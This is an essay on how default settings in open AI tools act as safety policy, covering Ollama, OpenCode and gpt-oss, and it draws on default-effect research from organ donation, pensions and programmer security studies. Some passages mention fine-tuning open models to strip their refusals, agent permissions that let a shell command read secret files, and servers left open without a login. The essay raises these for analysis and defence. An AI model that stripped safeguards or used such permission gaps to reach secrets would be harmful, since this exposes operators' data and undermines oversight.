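# Default settings as safety policy for open AI models and tools

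## What is a default setting in an open AI model or tool, and who chooses it?

A default setting is what a system does when its user hasn't chosen otherwise. A new phone, for example, rings at a volume the manufacturer chose. AI systems also have defaults, and some affect safety, such as whether a stranger on the internet can send requests to a server or whether an AI agent has to ask before it deletes a file.

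With a closed service such as ChatGPT, one company chooses these settings and also runs the system. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes outside programs reaching such a model through a public API, a connection for sending requests, while the provider keeps control of the model and the systems it runs on. If a setting turns out badly, the provider can change it for every customer at once. People download copies of open models and tools and run them themselves. The settings come with each copy, and whoever chose them may never learn what happens to it.

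### Open models, open-source tools and the chain between them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers it acquired in training) anyone can download and run. A recent example is Ergo, a model for programming and office work that Amazon (2026) released on 1 December and advertised as something customers could run on their own hardware or customise with their own data. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the code, but open-weight models need not meet that standard. Ergo comes under a licence that Amazon wrote itself. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that custom licences of this kind are spreading, though many of them restrict what people may do with the model.

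The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, explains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that it needed a separate definition for AI because an AI system combines code with data, configuration options, documentation and weights. Defaults can be set in any of these, which is one reason they are hard to track.

Several parties stand between the company that trains a model and the person who types into it. The developer trains the model and publishes the files, usually on a model hub, a website for downloading models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Running a model requires serving software, a program that loads the model and answers requests over a network. The software's maintainers, the people or company that decide what goes into it, often have no connection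 to the model's developer. An integrator may then build the model or the software into its own product. The operator installs and runs the resulting system, and the end user uses it. The system may also affect people who never use it, such as loan applicants.

These are roles, and one organisation often fills several, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out. For example, Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that customers can use Ergo through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face. Amazon operates the model for Bedrock customers, but it is only the developer for those who download it, and its internal safety processes no longer apply once the model is downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers' controls generally do not reach the people who retrain,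 host or redeploy a model after release.

### Five kinds of default

The word "default" usually calls to mind a box that somebody has already ticked. Open AI systems have at least five things that work like one. Most of the examples below come from Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models on one's own machine, and from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. (An agent is a program that lets a model act, by running commands or editing files, as well as reply.)

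- A preset value: Ollama listens on the address 127.0.0.1, by which a computer refers to itself, so other machines cannot connect.
- A missing feature: Ollama's local API has no login, so there is none for the operator to switch on.
- An example value in the documentation: where Ollama explains how to change a setting on a Mac, the sample line sets the server's address to 0.0.0.0, which opens it to every network the machine is on.
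- A behaviour trained into the model: OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice.
- A permission granted to an agent: OpenCode lets its agent run commands without asking first.

Default settings differ in how much work they take to change. An operator can change a preset value or a permission with a line of text. Adding a missing login means putting other software in front of the server, and changing a trained behaviour may take fine-tuning, which is further training on new data.

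The example value differs from the other items on the list because the person does type something. It still belongs there because someone who pastes a command has rarely weighed each part of it. For example, Ollama's sample line appears under general instructions for changing settings, so a reader who came to adjust the model's memory use will find a line that opens the server to the network. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) calls network-wide exposure Ollama's "recommended deployment posture" for several users. That seems a little strong for a sample value, but it describes fairly well what a hurried reader would take away.

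### One laptop, three downloads

Suppose someone wants a coding assistant that runs on their own laptop. They install Ollama and OpenCode, then type "ollama launch opencode", which Ollama says needs "No environment variables or config files". They pick gpt-oss-20b from Ollama's short list of recommended local models. It is the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model is old by now, but OpenAI documented it well.

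They have made three decisions: which server, which model and which agent. Other people had already made the rest.

| What happens if the person changes nothing | Who decided | Kind of default |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of model starts from a short recommended list | Ollama | Example value |
| The model refuses some harmful requests | OpenAI | Trained behaviour |
| The server accepts connections only from the same computer | Ollama | Preset value |
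| The server asks nobody for a password | Ollama | Missing feature |
| The server starts at login and downloads its own updates | Ollama | Preset value |
| Cloud models and web search stay available | Ollama | Preset value |
| The agent runs commands and edits files without asking | OpenCode | Permission |
| The agent reads and edits files outside the project folder without asking | OpenCode | Permission |
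| The agent asks before reading files that usually hold passwords and keys | OpenCode | Permission |

OpenCode's *Permissions* page describes an ordered list of rules in which the last matching rule applies. The agent asks for permission if no rule matches, but this fallback never applies under the base policy because its first rule allows every action on every resource. Later rules make an exception for ".env" files, where programmers often keep passwords. According to the published rules, that exception covers the agent's file-reading tool but not a shell command that prints the same file, which the first rule allows.

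OpenCode could have chosen a stricter default. The same page opens with an example of one, which it calls a common setup, where the agent asks before running most shell commands and is not allowed to push code to a shared repository. The code editor Zed did choose a stricter default for its own agent. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, versions before 0.224.0 had a setting to always allow the agent's actions, which was off by default. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used general-purpose agents that resemble OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It found that running them securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, which suggests that they are not secure by default.

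Ollama's documentation gives a default context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of 4,096 tokens (fragments of words), but recommends at least 64,000 for OpenCode. OpenCode users will probably raise this setting soon, because the assistant works badly until they do. Letting an agent edit files without asking doesn't make it work badly, so nothing similar leads users to check the permissions page.

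The table does not show one gap in responsibility for safety. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers and businesses will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models OpenAI serves itself, and that others will make their own decisions about safety. In this example, the others are Ollama, OpenCode and one person with a laptop. Hammouchi and Lenzini see a recurring pattern in serving software, whose makers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Here the operator is also the end user, who may not know that they are responsible for these protections.

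Even so, Ollama's preset address protects the laptop reasonably well from outsiders. On a rented server, the same software can end up open to the whole internet. Many people would install it there with Docker, a tool that packs a program and everything it needs into a "container". The command Ollama supplies for this includes "-p 11434:11434", which tells Docker to pass network traffic on port 11434 through to the container. If the command names no address, Docker accepts that traffic on all of the server's addresses. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* page calls this "insecure by default". *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ollama also listens on every address inside the container. It still has no login, so unless a firewall blocks the traffic, anybody on the internet can use or delete the model.

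Writing "127.0.0.1:" in front of the port numbers would have prevented this, but no one person is clearly responsible for leaving it out. Docker chose what a bare port number means, Ollama published a server without a login and a command that uses a bare port number, and the operator pasted the command.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who call defaults the real safety policy of open AI may be making an empirical claim, that defaults largely determine how safe running systems are, or a normative one, that whoever sets a default should answer for it. Answering for it could mean anything from publishing a fix to paying damages.

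The empirical claim already depends on what counts as a default. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 Ollama servers open to the internet on the last day of a year-long scan, although a plain installation accepts no outside connections. If only preset values count, those servers are evidence against the claim, since somebody departed from the preset. If missing logins and copied commands count too, they look more like evidence for it. The wider reading seems better to me​—

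few people who paste an installation command think of themselves as changing a setting. A scan from outside also cannot tell how each server came to be open, so the count alone settles nothing.

Even if the empirical claim is true, the normative one does not follow. Xu and colleagues want the makers of serving software to set safer defaults because defaults reach many operators at once, while exposed servers come and go too fast for individual warnings to achieve much. They also want cloud companies to detect open servers and alert their customers, because these companies have a similar reach. Ten hosting providers accounted for nearly half of the scan's observations. Those providers did not choose Ollama's settings, but they would also be answerable for the harm if being well placed to prevent it were enough to make someone answerable. Few people would accept that without further argument.

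Influencing an outcome by setting a default makes someone responsible for the harm only if further conditions hold. The person should have been able to foresee the harm, and Hammouchi and Lenzini support this condition by calling exposure a predictable consequence of how the software divides security work. A safer default must also have been available without too much burden, including on users who wanted the convenience. Finally, the operator must not have knowingly accepted the risk. Open-source licences typically offer the code "as is" in an attempt to secure that acceptance. Each condition can hold for one default and fail for another. For example, a company that leaves out a login to attract users is in a different position from a volunteer who never expected anyone to use the software.

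The normative claim does not depend on the empirical one, either. Even if nearly everyone changed their settings on the first day, a maintainer who shipped a dangerous preset might still have some obligation to the one person who kept it and got hurt.

Several people may each have a part in setting a default, as with the Docker command. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that in AI supply chains generally, no single actor has a complete picture of the system, and moral responsibility is spread over parties who may be hard to identify. This is a reason to ask who could most easily have prevented a given harm, rather than to conclude that nobody is accountable.

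### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Safety writing often groups deliberate and accidental harm together. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) defines an AI security issue to include "adversarial or accidental conditions", and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats protection against "misuse and malfunction" together. A discussion of defaults needs to separate the two, because a default affects the people who leave it in place.

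An accident, in this sense, happens to people who haven't changed the settings. For example, a coding agent overwrites the wrong folder, or an intruder finds a server that has no login. The second case counts because the test is what the operator did with the settings, and the operator meant no harm even though the intruder did. It also counts as an accident if the operator opened the server by following the official instructions, because they changed a setting without choosing to take a risk.

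Deliberate misuse comes from people who change settings on purpose, such as someone who removes a model's refusals to get help with a crime. A default can at most hinder them. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that the company could not then revoke their access. Safety tools shipped alongside a model, such as content filters, are even weaker, because anyone who has the model can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The paper also reports thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

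The same default can therefore protect well against one sort of harm and poorly against the other. A login requirement would keep intruders off a careless operator's server but would not stop an operator who runs the model for fraud. Who should be held responsible also depends on the sort of harm. After an accident, there may be no wrongdoer in the supply chain, only a series of people who each left something for the next person to handle. After deliberate misuse, the culprit is obvious, and the dispute is over whether anyone else shares the blame for making the misuse easy.

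## How strongly do defaults shape what people end up with?

Whether defaults determine how safe AI systems are depends first on how often people keep the default settings. The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Under an opt-in system, people count as donors after death only if they registered, while under an opt-out system they count unless they objected.

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein proposed that countries short of organs switch from opt-in to opt-out donation, based partly on an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and say whether they would be donors there. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to donate, and 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% agreed.

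The third group had to choose without a preset answer, so its result suggests what people want. That result was close to the opt-out group's, so opt-in seemed to be keeping willing people off the register. But the choices were hypothetical, and the groups were small. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, count 54 people under opt-in and 46 in the third group.

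Johnson and Goldstein found a wider gap in European consent rates. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, put the averages at 98% in seven opt-out countries and about 15% in four opt-in countries. However, the two figures measure different things, because everyone in the 15% had signed up, while the 98% includes anyone who hadn't objected, even if they had never thought about it.

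### Why people keep the preset option

Psychologists usually explain the default effect by ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Endorsement means people read the default as advice from whoever chose it. Endowment means they treat the default as something they already have, and mind losing it more than they value the alternative.

Someone may never open OpenCode's permissions page because they don't want to spend the time, because they assume the developers chose sensibly, or because they have got used to an agent that doesn't interrupt them. An easier settings page would help someone short of time, but probably not someone who takes the default as expert advice.

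Ease is the simplest of the three to quantify. In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) use a model in which v is how much a person would rather be a donor than not, and c is the effort of declaring a choice. Under opt-in, only people with v above c register. Under opt-out, only people with v below −c object. If F(x) is the share of people whose v is below x, opt-out raises the share of donors by F(c) − F(−c), which is the share of people who don't care enough either way to fill in a form.

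For the same reason, defaults do little against deliberate misuse, where the gain people expect far outweighs the effort. Requiring more effort would stop only people whose interest was already weak.

The usual reference for the overall size of the effect is *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out from earlier studies. These covered 73,675 people, 41,952 of them in a single comparison. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that the opt-in and opt-out groups differed by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by convention. In the 38 comparisons where people simply accepted or declined, opt-out raised acceptance by about 27 percentage points.

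Results varied widely around the average. Opt-out significantly raised uptake in 46 of the comparisons, made no significant difference in ten and significantly lowered uptake in two. In one experiment on vaccinating boys against human papillomavirus, which White and colleagues cite, 75% of parents agreed under opt-in and only 52% under opt-out. Similarly, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) reports that when the Netherlands adopted opt-out for organ donation, many people who had already registered as donors changed their status to non-donor.

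Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of the variation in default effects. Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions and smaller ones in environmental decisions, and they worked better when they operated through endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference, which is surprising because people often attribute default effects to laziness. White and colleagues point out that all the characteristics in the analysis together reduced the unexplained variance by only 6.7%, so the average effect (d = 0.68) is a poor forecast for any particular setting.

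White and colleagues think that how long people have to decide accounts for some of the rest. They gave online participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either donating or keeping the money as the default. Later experiments limited the decision time, in some cases to two seconds. The default mattered more when people decided quickly and made little or no difference when they had longer. This was true even if they didn't know about the limit.

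The stake was only ten cents, and the paper's list of earlier studies includes pension enrolment, a slow decision with a large default effect. Still, the finding fits the person from the previous section who pastes an installation command and moves on. It gives less reason to expect the same of a team that spends a week planning a server.

### How much of the effect is publication bias?

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias and found, if anything, the reverse. They estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because such tests can mislead when results vary so much.

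A sharper dispute began in 2022 over nudges in general, meaning changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) described a pooling of 14 meta-analyses in which the average nudge effect also became indistinguishable from zero after correction.

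The evidence for defaults holds up better than the evidence for most nudges, but it is still uncertain. Maier and colleagues found the evidence undecided for nudges that change the structure of a decision, the category that includes defaults, with a corrected estimate of 0.12 and a range from zero to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues, who included Goldstein, were more favourable and made defaults an exception to their scepticism. They relied on the Jachimowicz meta-analysis, which Johnson co-wrote, so the exception is not independent confirmation, though it may still be correct.

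The near-zero averages have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the published estimates were positive. The corrections assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The same data could arise if most nudges have a tiny positive effect and a few have a large one. Even in the models behind the near-zero averages, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the raw and corrected averages are both meaningless because they combine results that aren't comparable.

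That last argument seems right for nudges as a whole, but only partly right for defaults, which at least share a design. The other estimate for defaults, d = 0.58 in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, is much less precise, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00 based on 14 observations. Field results are another reason to expect smaller effects than the published average. Kessler and Roth cite a comparison in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic studies but by 1.4 points in trials run by the two largest US nudge units, which test such methods for government. Those trials covered many kinds of nudge, so they don't measure the effect of defaults alone.

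### From a recorded choice to an outcome

Most of these studies measure what people choose or fail to choose. Whether that produces the intended result depends on what happens next, which differs a lot between privacy settings, pensions and organ donation.

Defaults affect outcomes most directly in privacy settings. In an experiment that Bellman, Johnson and Lohse published in 2001, 48% of participants agreed to be notified about further health surveys when they had to tick a box to opt in, while 96% ended up agreeing when they had to tick a box to opt out. The wording changed along with the default, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the default alone.

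In a field experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from the first screen of website cookie pop-ups raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020). Removing the button resembles a missing feature more than a preset value, since users could still refuse if they looked further. In either case, the website can act on the answer immediately, without asking anyone to confirm it.

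Pension defaults have to last for decades. At a company that Madrian and Shea studied in 2001, 86% of new employees joined the retirement plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Governments and employers took this as a sign that automatic enrolment would greatly increase saving.

Later research has revised the benefit downwards, because the jump in enrolment, though real, was a poor measure of how much people saved. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, followed nine American company plans over a longer period. Employees often left their jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they went. Taking this into account, the paper estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Some evidence also suggests that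 automatic enrolment can increase household debt, in which case part of the extra saving is borrowed.

With organ donation, still more has to happen after the choice. Hospital staff must identify a potential donor, usually a brain-dead patient in intensive care, and have the surgeons and equipment to recover the organs. In most countries they also consult the family. Families "almost always make the final call", as Steffel and colleagues put it, and they approve donation less often than the donors would.

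Opt-out can make the family's decision harder. A registered donor under opt-in has clearly said yes, but a donor under opt-out may never have sent in a form. Family refusals rose in Chile after it adopted opt-out, but not in Wales. Kessler and Roth tested how people interpret silence by asking 803 Americans what relatives should do when the deceased had not registered. The share who said the family should donate was 38% if the deceased had left an opt-in box blank and 27% if the deceased had chosen "no".

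How staff approach the family also matters. In one study of cornea donation that Steffel and colleagues describe, 82% of families agreed when a coordinator asked in person and 55% agreed when asked by telephone. In Spain, donation rose only about ten years after the country passed its opt-out law, by which time it had placed transplant coordinators in hospitals and built a national network around them. Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2014), in *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, allow that the law may have contributed to these changes, but it evidently was not enough without them.

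Even the recorded choice is less predictable than the 2003 experiment suggested. Kessler and Roth gave 1,043 Massachusetts residents a chance to change their real donor status. Among the 377 who were not yet registered, a compulsory yes-or-no question produced slightly fewer registrations than an opt-in box, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2003 experiment, where the choice was hypothetical, the compulsory question had produced a gain of 37 percentage points. Changes to the question on driving-licence forms in California, New York and Hawaii also had little effect. Kessler and Roth could not test opt-out registration because American law rules it out. But their result weakens the inference that a large majority of people were willing to register and only needed to be made to answer.

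A default can therefore change the recorded choice without changing the outcome, and this is more likely when more people have to act between the two. AI defaults also differ in how much they depend on people acting. Ollama applies its preset address every time it starts, much as a website applies a cookie choice. A warning in a model card is more like an entry in a donor register, because it protects people only if an integrator or operator acts on it.

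### What happened when countries switched

Comparisons between countries generally find more organ donation under opt-out. Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 such studies and found donation roughly 30% higher in opt-out countries on average. Shepherd and colleagues compared 48 countries from 2000 to 2012 and found 14.2 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 10.0 under opt-in. Opt-out countries had fewer living donors, who give a kidney or part of a liver (5.5 per million against 9.4), but still transplanted more kidneys in total.

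But opt-out countries differ from opt-in countries in other ways. In the 26 countries that Felder and Abbasi studied, most opt-out countries had Catholic majorities and most opt-in countries did not, and all five common-law countries used opt-in. Researchers can adjust for differences like these only if they can measure them. Comparing a country before and after it switches avoids part of the problem, because its religion and legal tradition stay much the same.

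Dallacker and colleagues compared deceased organ donation before and after the switch to an opt-out default in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. They excluded the rest of the 39 opt-out countries they found because those countries lacked data from before the switch or had already presumed consent in practice. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the default. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

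Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, added living donors and a comparison group. They used difference-in-differences to compare six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in, from 2000 to 2023. For example, if donation fell by five per million in a country that switched and by one in countries that didn't, this method would attribute the additional fall of four to the switch, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The researchers also adjusted for national income and road deaths.

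The table gives their estimates of the yearly change in donors per million people. An asterisk marks results statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Country | Switched | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
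| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

On average, deceased donation rose by 7%, which could easily be chance, and living donation fell by 29%. The total fell by 3.38 donors per million, which could also be chance. This total is a little misleading because a deceased donor can provide two kidneys and several other organs, while patients who receive a kidney from a living donor tend to live longer.

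The average change in deceased donors describes no country well. Argentina and Wales gained about five donors per million and England lost more than three, even though all three adopted the same kind of default, presumed consent that families could at first overrule. The average also weights every country equally, so Slovakia affects it as much as England does.

Living donation fell in all six countries, which looks more consistent, but only the three that switched in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, had falls that are significant on their own. If the pandemic disrupted living donation more in Britain and the Netherlands than in the comparison countries, the method would attribute the difference to the new law. The researchers repeated the analysis without 2020 to 2023 and report results in the same direction. But that excludes all the data from after the English, Dutch and Scottish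 switches, so the check depends on Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, where the estimates are least precise.

### When people rely on a default too much

The law changed the rules only for deceased donors, so the fall in living donation, if it is real, needs an explanation. Güntürkün and colleagues propose "crowding out", in which people hear that everyone is now a donor, assume that more organs are available, and feel less need to donate one themselves.

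A first survey of 435 people in Germany, which has opt-in organ donation, and Austria, which has opt-out, found that Austrians were less willing to give an organ to a friend, acquaintance, distant relative or stranger, but equally willing to give one to close family. Austrians also agreed more that existing donors already met the need, though on average they still disagreed. They averaged about 2.7 on a seven-point scale of agreement, compared with 2.0 in Germany. Austrian respondents had just been told that 99.5% of Austrians were registered, which may have caused some of the difference.

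Three randomised experiments support parts of the explanation:

- Among 1,721 Germans and Austrians who imagined living under one system or the other, opt-out reduced willingness to give to friends and acquaintances by about a third of a point when 85% of people were registered. It had no clear effect when only 15% were.
- Among 1,582 Germans, mentioning the organ shortage made people less inclined to think supply was sufficient and more willing to donate to a stranger.
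- Among 1,225 people in Switzerland, which was preparing to switch, a realistic account of how little opt-out achieves also reduced the belief that supply was sufficient. Willingness to donate hardly moved.

The change found in the surveys also seems too small to explain the fall in living donation. The surveys found less willingness to help friends and strangers but no change towards close family, and altruistic donations made up only about 10% of living kidney donations in Britain in 2019–20. Even if all of these had stopped, living donation would not have fallen by 29%. Unless the 10% figure leaves out many gifts to friends and distant relatives, something else must account for most of the fall.

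Felder and Abbasi offer another explanation, in which relatives respond to the actual supply of organs. In their model, a relative weighs the loss l from giving a kidney against αu, where u is the patient's benefit and α, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the relative cares about the patient. If the patient has a probability p of getting a kidney from a deceased donor anyway, the relative donates only when αu − l is at least pαu, so fewer relatives donate as p rises. To isolate the causal effect of supply, they used deaths from injuries, which change the number of kidneys available from deceased donors. They attribute half of the higher rate of living donation in opt-in countries to a lower supply of organs from deceased donors.

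A relative who holds back from donating because a suitable kidney is likely to arrive is making a reasonable decision. But if the relative holds back because a law sounds effective, when deceased donation has barely changed, the patient is worse off. Both may be happening, but the second is the concern for safety settings, because people who trust a default can relax other precautions, including ones the default was never meant to replace.

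An operator who hears that an AI tool is secure by default could put off setting up a firewall or stop checking what an agent has done. The organ studies cannot show that operators behave this way, but they suggest that makers should say what a protective default does not cover as well as what it does. For example, Ollama's preset address does not protect against programs already running on the laptop.

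## Do developers and administrators keep defaults too?

Pension savers and organ donors mostly make decisions outside their own line of work. Someone who installs a model on a rented server may have run servers for years, so we might expect them to read through the settings and correct the bad ones. Configuration files give some evidence of whether they do.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied the settings of three server programs. For a commercial storage system, they had the settings of every customer on one version, many thousands in all. From files people had posted online, they gathered 168 complete configurations for the web server Apache and 260 for the database MySQL. They also went through support cases and forum posts to find the causes of reported configuration errors.

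| Software | Settings that most users had changed | Reported errors that came from wrongly keeping a default |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 25 of 412 | 94 of 207 |
| Apache | 15 of 90 | 7 of 40 |
| MySQL | 22 of 221 | 24 of 45 |

Many of these settings control internals that hardly anyone needs to change, so the middle column doesn't prove neglect. The right-hand column is more worrying because it covers cases where the default was wrong for the machine and the administrator kept it anyway. One case involved Hadoop, which stores and processes data across many machines. Its default data folder was in a temporary directory, and a dozen machines lost data after they restarted. These cases all come from people who asked for help, so they can't show how often keeping a default leads to trouble.

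The storage customers mostly employed professional administrators, but many people who run servers today are not professionals. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) points out that cloud hosting had brought in many administrators with limited expertise and little interest in the work.

UIE's *Do users change their settings?* (2011), an informal account by a usability firm, points the other way. It reports that programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of a program's options, and in some cases 80%, while other users rarely changed any. Both findings could be right, because Xu, Jin and colleagues found that administrators more often changed settings whose effects they could see. A programmer sees an editor's layout all day, but a missing password has no visible effect until an intruder gets in.

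### Programmers who were not asked for security

Researchers have tested programmers on storing passwords, a task where the safe option takes a deliberate step. A website should store a hash of each password rather than the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Before hashing, the program should add a random value, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Some programming frameworks include code for this, but the programmer has to find it and use it.

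In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the user registration code for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half nothing about security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made code for password storage, and the rest had to build their own. A follow-up brought the total to 40 students. Twelve of the 20 students told to store passwords securely did so, and none of the other 20 did.

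Spring did help the students who went looking for its password-storage code. All but one of those who used it to store passwords safely scored 6 out of 7 for security, while the safe solutions that students built without it scored from 2 to 6.

Many of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019) therefore posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance programmers for a similar job, offering €100 or €200. They excluded one who suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers told to store passwords securely, 13 did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not told to. The higher fee made no detectable difference, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

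The marking was generous, since only seven of those 17 "secure" submissions scored 6 out of 7, the highest mark anyone got, and five used an obsolete hash function with no salt. Eight freelancers at some point relied on Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One of them thought it "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found developers who stored passwords unsafely while believing they followed best practice.

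These experiments compared programmers who were asked to store passwords safely with programmers who weren't. In every group, programmers had to add safe storage themselves, so the results show that they leave an optional protection off, but not whether they would leave it on if it were the default. The researchers couldn't test that because they found no framework that stored passwords safely by default.

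The freelancers' code contains a small comparison of this kind. Seven of them eventually chose bcrypt, a hash function that adds a random salt automatically, so all seven had one. Five chose a function that asks the programmer for a salt, and all five supplied something, although one used a fixed value. Of the 17 who chose functions that neither add nor ask for a salt, three added one. The freelancers picked their own functions, so those who picked bcrypt may have known more to begin with. But *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar pattern in a programming contest among nine professional teams. Protections that a framework applied automatically made the teams' websites safer, while the teams tended to forget or neglect those they had to apply themselves.

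### Libraries that choose for the programmer

Acar and colleagues ran a larger experiment, on cryptography libraries (collections of ready-made encryption code). They recruited 256 Python programmers through the code-sharing site GitHub and assigned each to one of five libraries. Two of these, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, leave details such as key length to the programmer. The designers of the other three, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, aimed to make them simple, partly by making more of those choices in advance.

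Among working solutions, the odds of being secure were 19 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto, 25 times as high with Keyczar and 11 times as high with PyNaCl. The probabilities differ by less than the odds. If 20% of PyCrypto solutions were secure, for example, odds 19 times as high would mean that about 83% of cryptography.io solutions were. Developers' skills mattered much less. Experience with Python made no noticeable difference to security, and a background in security multiplied the odds of a secure solution by about 1.6, which could be chance.

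This is better evidence than the password studies that defaults affect skilled people, because the researchers assigned the libraries. But the libraries also differed in their documentation and features, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of defaults. Many participants also dropped out, more from some groups than others. Keyczar had the best security record but was so hard to use that its group produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. Outside an experiment, a programmer who gives up on a safe library will probably switch to another, which may be less safe.

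Even with safer libraries, programmers were not good judges of their own code's security. Across all five libraries, about a fifth of the solutions were insecure even though the programmer thought they were secure.

### What happened when vendors changed a default

An experiment lasts a few hours, and nobody attacks the result. But when a vendor changes a default in an existing product, old copies stay in use and attackers can adapt.

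The open-source database MongoDB changed the same default in two steps. Early versions accepted connections from other machines and required no password. The security firm Snyk, quoted in *How to secure MongoDB instances to avoid ransom attacks* (2017), explains that from version 2.6 the supplied configuration file made the database listen only on 127.0.0.1, the address Ollama uses. The database still required no password.

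MongoDB 2.6 came out in 2014. In December 2016 somebody began emptying open MongoDB databases and leaving ransom notes in them. Other groups joined in, and by January 2017 they had hit more than 20,000 installations, according to Security Affairs' *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*. By early September 2017, new groups had hit another 26,000 in less than a week, SecurityWeek reported.

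There are at least three ways a database could still be open more than two years after the safer file appeared:

- The owner had never upgraded. Security Affairs quotes a count in which about 78% of hosts ran versions with known vulnerabilities.
- The owner had installed it with Docker. Adlice's *Apocalypse now* warns that the container version came open to the world with no password, and the command it gives for fixing this is for version 3.0, which is newer than 2.6. The fix is the same as for Ollama's Docker command.
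- The owner's website ran on a different machine from the database, so the owner let the database accept outside connections and didn't add a password.

An owner in the last group overrode one default, but the damage came from another that they kept. The attack counts don't separate the three groups, so they don't show how well the first change worked for people who left it in place.

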